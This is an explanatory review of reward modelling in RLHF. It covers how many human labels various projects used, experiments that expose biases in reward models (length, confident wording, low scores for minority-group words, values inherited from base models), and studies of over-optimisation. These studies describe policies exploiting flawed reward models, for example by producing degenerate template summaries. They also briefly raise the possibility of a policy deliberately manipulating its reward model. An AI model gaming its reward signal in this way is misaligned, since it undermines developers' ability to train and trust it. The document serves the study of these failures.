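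Accuracy also does not reflect how far apart the scores are, which affects what PPO learns, and it measures agreement with labellers even when their standard is wrong.

### How many labels later systems used

Later developers moved from one task to thousands. The table gives the human labels behind several reward models, including earlier ones for comparison.

| Project | What people judged | Human labels |
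|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Story continuations | 5,000 choices among four |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | Up to 60,000 choices among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 64,832 pairs |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Responses to all kinds of instructions | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Chatbot responses | Over 1 million pairs |
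| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | Chatbot responses | Fewer than 500,000 verified pairs |

The InstructGPT rankings imply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses labellers ranked for each prompt, but the pairs overlap heavily. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that only 4.2% of user prompts were requests for a summary. If labellers' prompts had a similar mix, the reward model was trained on about 1,400 summarisation prompts, far fewer than the 2020 project used. This smaller number was workable because labels for one task also help train the reward model for others. Making up facts, for example, is a fault in many tasks.

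The InstructGPT team also tested whether the reward model had learned the preferences of particular labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on the others. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This suggests that about 33,000 rankings were enough to bring a 6-billion-parameter reward model close to the level of agreement between people. But most of the ranked responses came from supervised models, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on responses from a policy after long reinforcement learning.

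Wang and colleagues later trained strong 70-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of careful human annotations much smaller than Llama 2's million comparisons. How well a small dataset works depends on the model trained on it. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model with at most 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 alone, and it averaged 63.6 on seven benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues released scored 71.6. The training methods also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap. When trained on HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, the smaller model scored 68.2.

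### Dividing the work between people and models

For Skywork-Reward-V2 (July 2025), Liu and colleagues tried to make better use of existing labels. More than 99% of their 40 million pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and many of the labels also came from language models. People checked only a small part of the collection. The team reports fewer than 500,000 checked pairs, but its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months would produce only 80,000 to 120,000.

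Before annotators judged a pair of responses, a language model described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good response, and how to decide between the two. Annotators used these notes to judge the pairs, starting with objective and uncontroversial ones, and discarded pairs with no clear winner.

The system then used the human labels to select other pairs for the language models to judge. For each human-labelled pair, the current reward model gave a probability p that the response the human chose was better. If p was at most 0.5, the system retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four more and a pair with p = 0.9 only one. Most new labels therefore went to pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. Several language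 models judged each retrieved pair, and the system combined their verdicts.

The human contribution made a large difference. The researchers began with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks and improved its training data in three ways:

| What annotators had | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The language model's notes as well | 72.1 |
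| Notes, search engines, language models and detailed rules for using them | 74.2 |

People without help added 0.4 points, and people with notes and tools added 3.2. Language models without human guidance added 0.1 in a similar test. Over all eight rounds, filtering by language models and the best reward model so far brought the score to 74.2, compared with 79.0 when human labels guided the process. Training on the same pairs without filtering reached 72.2.

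The researchers also measured how often different methods reproduced their verified labels. On objective questions, people without tools matched 81% of the labels, language models alone matched 75%, and language models guided by human examples matched 93%. This test favours the guided method, because people had used language models and search engines to produce the verified labels.

### Why pooling datasets fell short

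Liu and colleagues also pooled nearly 40 public datasets without curating them. A reward model trained on the pooled data scored 68.9 on average, while one trained on the best single collection scored 69.4. That half-point difference could be chance, but the comparison with the curated data is clearer. Their smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 70.9 after training on the curated 26 million pairs.

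The result was poor partly because the datasets use different standards for a good response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF matched the preferences of users of a public chatbot ranking on 41.9% of pairs, worse than guessing. Its training labels favoured caution, while users of the ranking mostly wanted help, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the labels were careless. Pooling such datasets therefore creates the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

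Many of the rejected labels were also more useful when reversed. In a check, human annotators agreed with 86% of the labels that the automatic stage kept and 92% of those it reversed. Adding reversed pairs from the 14 million the team had discarded raised the average score of its best reward model from 85.8 to 88.6.

The curated data may have an advantage on benchmarks that it would not have with users. The process favours objective questions and drops unclear pairs, so it selects choices with one defensible answer, as benchmark designers do. About a quarter of the pairs that the language models described were subjective. On those, a reward model trained this way learns the preferences of fewer than 20 annotators and the rules they followed.

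### What sets the number of labels

These projects show what to consider when estimating how many labels to collect, though they don't give a standard number. One factor is the task, since a few obvious words can reveal a text's mood, while a good summary may differ from a bad one in a single omitted fact.

How much a reward model must learn from labels depends on its base model. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 and one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3, although the base models have about the same number of parameters. For a developer with few labels, trying several base models may be cheaper than collecting more data.

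The number of labels needed also depends on how far training will move the policy from the starting model. Human labels on the starting model's samples were enough for short continuations, but a developer who plans several rounds of training should keep part of the labelling budget for the later rounds.

The number of labels needed also depends on how accurate the labellers are. If they are right 75% of the time instead of 83%, it takes about 1.8 times as many labels to get the same information.

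Cheaper machine labels can make a fixed budget cover more data, though less than Liu and colleagues suggest in an example. Their example has a budget of $50,000, with human labels at $0.50 each, guided machine labels at $0.05 and automatic filtering at $0.01 per pair. They propose 50,000 human labels, then 500,000 machine labels and several million filtered pairs. But the labels alone would use the whole budget, and the filtering would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

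A first batch of labels can help a developer decide how many more to buy. Training reward models on a quarter, half and all of the batch shows roughly how accuracy changes with more data for that task and base model. The test set must be large enough to detect the change. At about 70% accuracy, a developer needs roughly 6,700 held-out comparisons to measure one reward model's accuracy to within 1.1 points, the gain from doubling the data in 2020.

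## Tests of what trained reward models respond to

Researchers test which features of a text a reward model responds to by building pairs of texts that differ in one known respect and checking which text gets the higher score. Held-out accuracy does not show this, because two summaries sampled from a language model usually differ in length, wording, coverage and accuracy at once, and the reward model could choose correctly based on any of these.

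### Pairs that differ in one respect

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labellers then chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which, and the reward models scored both. The table gives the share of pairs in which the edited version won.

| Effect of the edit | People | Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters |
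|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for the same tests, such as 62.6% instead of 66.0% for the larger model on shortening edits.

Overall, the larger model did almost as well as people, but it fell 10 points behind them on edits that made a summary shorter. The totals imply that only about a quarter of the edits did this, so the gap is hard to see in the average. Careless labelling can't explain the gap, because random mistakes pull people's rate towards 50%, and a reward model that had learned their preferences without their mistakes should have beaten their 76.2%. The model matched people when the edit added words, so it wasn't generally bad at spotting improvements. It apparently gave length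 more weight than the labellers did.

The researchers printed seven examples drawn at random from small edits that had moved the reward model's score by more than half a point, and six of the seven moved it in the right direction. In one of these, changing "loved" to "liked" raised the score by 0.82. The exception was a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. A labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64, equivalent to predicting that 65% of labellers would prefer the uncorrected version.

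They also built artificial pairs in which one text was meant to be clearly worse. The table gives the share of pairs in which the text meant to be better scored higher.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
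| Title of the post | Title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | The title written out twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
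| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The result for swapped roles is the most impressive. Swapping a girlfriend and boyfriend in a summary would barely change its ROUGE score, but the larger reward model detected such swaps 97% of the time, which suggests that it compares the summary with the events in the post.

Adding parameters raised accuracy on ordinary pairs but made two errors more common. The larger model scored a title written out twice above the title itself in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. It was also more likely to favour three random sentences.

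Adding the question "What should I do?" to summaries had the opposite pattern. The embarrassing stories came from a forum where people don't ask for advice, so the question misrepresented them. The smaller model still scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and their writers often wanted advice. The smaller model had probably learned to score a summary higher when it included a request for advice, whether or not the post contained one.

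The appendix does not report which summaries humans chose in the artificial pairs. Labellers might have preferred three sentences from the post to some of the weaker references, so those rows are less clear evidence of error than the rows with doubled titles.

### Agreement on ordinary pairs

The same reward models look much better on ordinary pairs. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often various rules picked the same summary as a labeller. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a rule could not match the labeller's choices just by picking the better model's summary.

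| Rule for choosing | Reddit, 1.3-billion baseline | Reddit, 6.7-billion baseline | Reddit, 6.7-billion final policy | News, supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller's choice | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Larger reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Smaller reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Summary that copies more | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
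| Higher ROUGE score | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Higher log-probability | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did, even on news articles, which its training data did not include. Combining several labellers' answers gave higher agreement. On the smaller baseline's summaries, the most common answer among at least three labellers matched another labeller's answer 74.4% of the time.

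ROUGE was useful only when the summaries were fairly poor, and it did no better than chance on the final policy's summaries. Log-probability, in the last row, measures how likely the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline was to write the summary. It is a sum with one negative term per token, so each extra token lowers it. Choosing the summary with the higher log-probability therefore meant choosing the longer of two Reddit summaries in at most about 30% of pairs. This preference for shorter summaries helps explain why the rule fell below 50% on the policy's summaries, where labellers tended to prefer the longer one.

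A reward model can agree with human labels on most test pairs and still make plain errors on unusual ones, because each kind of text affects accuracy only as often as it appears. If one pair in a thousand contained a doubled title, a reward model that got every such pair wrong would lose a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A test set of ordinary size would not reveal that loss. The error matters once a policy trained against the reward model starts to produce doubled text because it scores well.

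The agreement tables also need care when they seem to show a bias. On pairs from the 6.7-billion baseline, the larger reward model chose the longer summary 60.3% of the time and labellers chose it 56.9% of the time. The model seems to exaggerate the labellers' taste for length, but their random mistakes could produce the whole difference. Agreement of 70.8% between labellers implies, by the earlier calculation, that each is right about 82% of the time. Without mistakes, their rate for the longer summary would be

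50% + 6.9% / (2 × 0.82 − 1) ≈ 61%

This is almost the same as the reward model's rate. The shortening edits are better evidence of a bias in the model itself, because labellers' mistakes on those edits would hide the difference rather than create it.

### Three places where a bias can start

A reward model might give higher scores to texts with a certain feature because labellers prefer it, because it happened to coincide with good texts in the sampled pairs, or because the pretrained network already associated it with quality. Researchers could test each explanation with a different experiment.

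| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Who judges the texts, or how carefully | The texts |
| Sampled pairs | How often the feature appears in the winning text | The base model and the labelling |
| Pretrained network | The base model | The pairs and their labels |

The source of a reward model's bias also determines whether held-out accuracy can reveal it. If labellers favour a flaw in the text, a reward model that has learned to favour it too will agree with them more often, so its measured accuracy rises. Held-out accuracy also fails to reveal a bias learned from a quirk of the sampled pairs if the test pairs have the same quirk. A bias left over from pretraining may lower accuracy, but only on pairs where it changes which text the model prefers.

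### How much of the gain is length

Length explained about a third of the gap between policies trained on the 2020 Reddit labels and the supervised baseline. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect with reward models trained on three public datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, and Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of chatbot replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, one of which asked for a worse reply.

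Researchers sorted outputs from before and after PPO training by length, into bins 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the gain within each bin is zero because answers score no better than earlier answers of the same length.

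| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer text | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the pairs for length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
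| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%. The method also counts any useful content in longer answers as a length effect, so it gives an upper limit on how much of the gain came from padding.

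Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with no reward model at all. The reward depended only on how close an output came to a target length L:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

Language models acting as judges preferred the length-trained policies' outputs to the supervised model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of comparisons. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the supervised model gave even longer outputs on WebGPT and RLCD, but those won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length with a KL penalty seems to have made the texts more detailed as well as longer. Even so, a reward model that does no better than rewarding length alone has gained very little from its labels.

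#### Why a slight preference in the data becomes a strong correlation

WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet length and reward correlate at 0.72. This is partly because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus per token would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation can mean that the model learned little besides length.

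The training records support this reading. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two texts in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer text higher, whether or not that choice matched the label.

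An intervention that doesn't target length supports the same conclusion. The researchers added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question, which teaches a reward model to check relevance. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.6 points.

#### Where the length bias came from

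To test whether an imbalance in the data causes the length bias, the researchers removed pairs until the preferred text was as likely to be shorter by a given amount as longer by that amount. On Stack this eliminated the correlation between length and reward. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. The length bias on Stack therefore came mostly from the sampled pairs.

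On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing. Balancing shrinks the dataset, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from having fewer labels. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. The preferred replies may have had some other feature that tends to come with length, such as more detail, or the pretrained network may have been biased towards long replies from the start. Training on the same balanced pairs from several base models would help distinguish these explanations.

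Labellers also contribute to the bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. A moderate preference for length may be reasonable, but a reward model that has learned only that ratings rise with length will keep rewarding longer text beyond the point where people prefer it.

### Confident wording

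Hosking and colleagues' main experiment concerns a bias that starts with labellers. They told language models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic well. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked each answer for factual errors, contradictions and other faults. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

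The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

The researchers' own labels are not neutral, because they knew what they were testing. But deliberately changing the tone gives better evidence than a correlation would. Ratings of overall quality also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness across all the answers, but this could be simply because good answers tend to sound confident.

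Two other results suggest how such errors arise. The researchers sometimes paired a question with an answer the same model had given to a different question. Crowd workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression had apparently affected their separate judgement of accuracy. When people freely rated overall quality from 1 to 5, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors much less.

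People who had to check for specific errors before giving an overall rating gave those errors more weight. Hosking and colleagues treat this as priming, which can distort a measurement, but it could also help a developer who wants labellers to care about accuracy.

None of these experiments trained a reward model, but one trained with the standard loss is likely to learn the bias, because confident wording helps predict the label. Balancing the data for tone would only partly reduce the problem, since labellers would still miss errors in confident answers, so someone also has to check the facts independently. The researchers report that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning amplified the bias, because the models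 also had different base networks and training data.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Edited pairs only test for biases that someone has thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by having each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

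Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" highest, with violent crimes and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest, with mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Visitors ranked the item "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st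 on average.

The visitors saw pictures, answered a vaguer question and were not a representative sample, so moderate disagreement is unsurprising. These differences are less likely to explain a drop of more than 6,000 places. Christian and colleagues suggest that the sampled pairs caused the drop. Datasets for training harmless chatbots contain many hateful replies, which labellers reject, and those replies mention minority groups far more often than the preferred ones do. A reward model can then learn to penalise the name of the group along with the insult. This explanation fits the pattern but is still a hypothesis. One could test it by adding pairs in which the preferred reply mentions the same groups, retraining, and checking whether the low scores disappear.

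The researchers also found that more common words tended to score higher. For the question about the greatest thing, the effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models, and it remained significant in five after they controlled for common words being more positive. They suspect that the effect comes from pretraining, where a network learns to give common words a high probability. But common words are also common in the preference data, so this test does not separate the two sources.

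### Biases inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up the difference between "love" and "freedom" with a cleaner test, which uses two lists of words from psychology. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom". The other covers communion, meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love" and "family". Among the ten reward models, those built on Llama consistently ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did, across 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

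#### Tracing the difference to the language models

The same difference appears in the probabilities that the language models give these words before any reward modelling. It appears in both the chat and pretrained versions of a small Gemma and a small Llama.

The researchers also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be turned around to give

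r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is the arbitrary constant for each prompt. For any two language models, this gives the reward that would turn the first, ρ, into the second, π. In practice the ratio is misleading for words that neither model would ever write. If one gives a nonsense token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 6.9, while a word whose probability rises from 20% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The nonsense token's value becomes negligible, and the real word's becomes 0.44.

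With Gemma as the starting point and Llama as the target, "Freedom" ranked highest of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

#### Changing only the base model

Developers may have trained the ten public reward models on different data, so these results don't prove that the difference comes from the base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the small Llama and the small Gemma, using the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. After training on about 77,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, the two reward models still differed in the same way. The gap narrowed early on but stopped changing about a third of the way through training.

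With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models shrank as the number of pairs grew, and closed at roughly 100,000. The choice of dataset made little difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models.

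This experiment isolates the effect of the base model more convincingly than the other studies isolate the effects of labellers or pairs. It also suggests a different explanation for the 2025 results. The earlier paper attributed the crimes at the bottom of one model's ranking and the code at the bottom of the other's to different training objectives. According to the 2026 paper, the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so the base models are a more likely cause.

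No particular balance between love and freedom is correct, so the gap shows an influence rather than an error. The gap was also measured on one-word answers to a question about values, a subject on which most preference datasets contain little direct evidence. A base model should influence a reward model most where the labels provide little evidence. Labels on summaries, for example, provide plenty of evidence about coverage and accuracy but hardly any about doubled titles.

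The 2020 probes contain a rough version of the same experiment, since the two sizes of reward model learned from the same kind of labels but started from different networks. Their error rates on doubled titles were 15% and 42%, which suggests that the starting network matters for summaries too, but each figure comes from a single training run. Training several reward models of each size on the same comparisons and repeating the probes on each would show how much of the difference is due to the network.

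## Experiments that optimise a policy harder against the reward model

A policy trained hard enough against a reward model may produce mostly the rare texts that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers study this by optimising against a fixed reward model with increasing strength and measuring true quality separately. They increase the strength by lowering the KL coefficient β or by raising N in best-of-N sampling. They measure true quality with human judges or with a gold reward model, a fixed model used in place of humans.

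### The distance covered by best-of-N sampling

Researchers usually measure how strongly a policy has been optimised by its KL divergence from the starting model. They estimate this divergence from samples for a trained policy, but can calculate it for best-of-N.

Let u be the chance that a single sample from the starting model scores lower than the output in question. For one random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a u below some value v only if all N samples do, which has probability vᴺ, so the density of u is N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over best-of-N outputs. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives

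KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The formula assumes that no two samples tie. If the starting model often produces identical samples, the true distance is smaller.

| N | Distance in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-N would need about 180 million samples per post to reach 18 nats, the KL divergence of the smaller final 2020 policy.

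### What labellers thought of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against the same reward model, each with a different KL coefficient, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased further, labellers liked them less while the reward model's predicted preference rate kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

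Small reductions in β move the policy much further from the supervised baseline. Policies trained against this reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away. Halving β increased the distance fivefold, close to the fourfold increase that the formula for normally distributed rewards gives.

The appendix prints summaries from a policy that had drifted about 250 nats from its starting point. Over a 48-token summary, this averages about 5 nats per token, so a typical token is roughly 180 times as probable as it was before optimisation. For a drift of 18 nats, the factor is about 1.5.

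Nearly all the printed over-optimised summaries follow one template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something or puts it off, "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", with harm "both personally and academically thoght wise", and the writer begs for help with "pls halp". In one reference summary, a landlord has left a fridge broken for a month. In the over-optimised version, the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". The researchers point out that the rough gist survives.

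The template partly resembles a good summary because it names an obstacle, its consequences and a request for advice. The tests on edited summaries had shown that the final reward model of the same size overvalued length and requests for advice. The policy seems to have found phrases that raise the score for almost any post. Labellers had probably seen few summaries with this kind of misspelling, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn to penalise it.

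This experiment used the third generation of reward model, not the final one. The third-generation model's training summaries came from at most 3.2 nats away, while the final model's came from up to 19 nats away, so the final model's peak may lie further out.

The same team used best-of-N to compare reward models with ROUGE. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the comparison is fair even though the two scales differ. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline. Although ROUGE uses the reference summary and the reward models do not, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower preference rate than with any of the three reward models.

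Stiennon and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward were about equally good. The PPO policy had drifted further to reach that reward.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring one win rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 human judgements, so a curve of ten win rates takes 24,000, more than a third as many labels as the 2020 training set. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these judgements by using a gold reward model in place of human labellers, much as the 2019 team had used a review classifier as a simulated labeller.

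Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They sampled pairs of responses to InstructGPT's varied prompts and marked whichever response had the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest and optimised against each, using best-of-N or PPO. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty.

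One of the questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer the 12-million-parameter reward model picked as N grew.

| N | Answer picked | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
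| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model picked the right answer from ten samples but preferred worse answers when it had more samples to choose from. The gold score varies erratically on a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls. The gold reward model also makes mistakes, such as rating the pothole answer slightly above the sponge answer.

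### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold score as a function of distance, d = √KL, with the starting model's score set to zero. In the table, a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a / 2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
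| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | a / b | exp(a/b) |

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-N and a − b·log d − b for reinforcement learning. Setting each to zero gives the distances in the second row, and substituting those into the formulas gives the scores in the third. The value a/2b is the distance at which the best-of-N score peaks, although a caption in the paper labels it as the maximum score.

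With best-of-N, the policy has lost its whole gain once d reaches twice its value at the peak, which is four times as many nats. With reinforcement learning, losing the whole gain takes about 7.4 times as many nats as reaching the peak, so the decline is slower.

The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48, at 55 nats. If b falls by 10%, the peak rises by about a quarter to 1.86 and moves to 106 nats. The same cut in b raises the best-of-N peak by only 11%.

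The evidence for the best-of-N formula is strong, because the researchers chose it after seeing results only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, because its slope is infinite at d = 0 and so it can't hold very close to the starting model. The alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse or needed another constant.

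*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data do not show which of the two is right.

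### Why the true score turns down

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain why the true reward falls under heavy optimisation. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Texts that score 2 points above the mean then have a true reward that is, on average, 1 point above the mean. Half of the apparent improvement is error, but the average true reward still rises with the score.

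Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn, and most of the b term, to a second kind of error. As the policy moves away from the texts in the training data, features such as length that correlated with quality in those texts stop doing so. In other InstructGPT experiments, the researchers saw optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

They also mentioned that a policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that the formulas might fail for stronger ones.

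### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With 90,000 training comparisons, larger reward models gave higher gold scores under both methods, and the constants changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the downturn.

A larger policy's gold score did not start to decline sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just two policy sizes.

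More comparisons raised the gold score too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers checked whether these runs had been too short, and found that repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

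The constants a and b did not follow a clean pattern as the number of comparisons changed, so these experiments gave no formula for how many labels are needed for a given amount of optimisation.

### A law for the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy drift K nats. Let p be the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, which reflects how much labels on one prompt help with another. Then the average gain over the starting model is at most

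s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, s√(2K), is also the best possible gain in the simulated sentiment task. It comes from the drift alone and would apply even if the developer knew every true reward.

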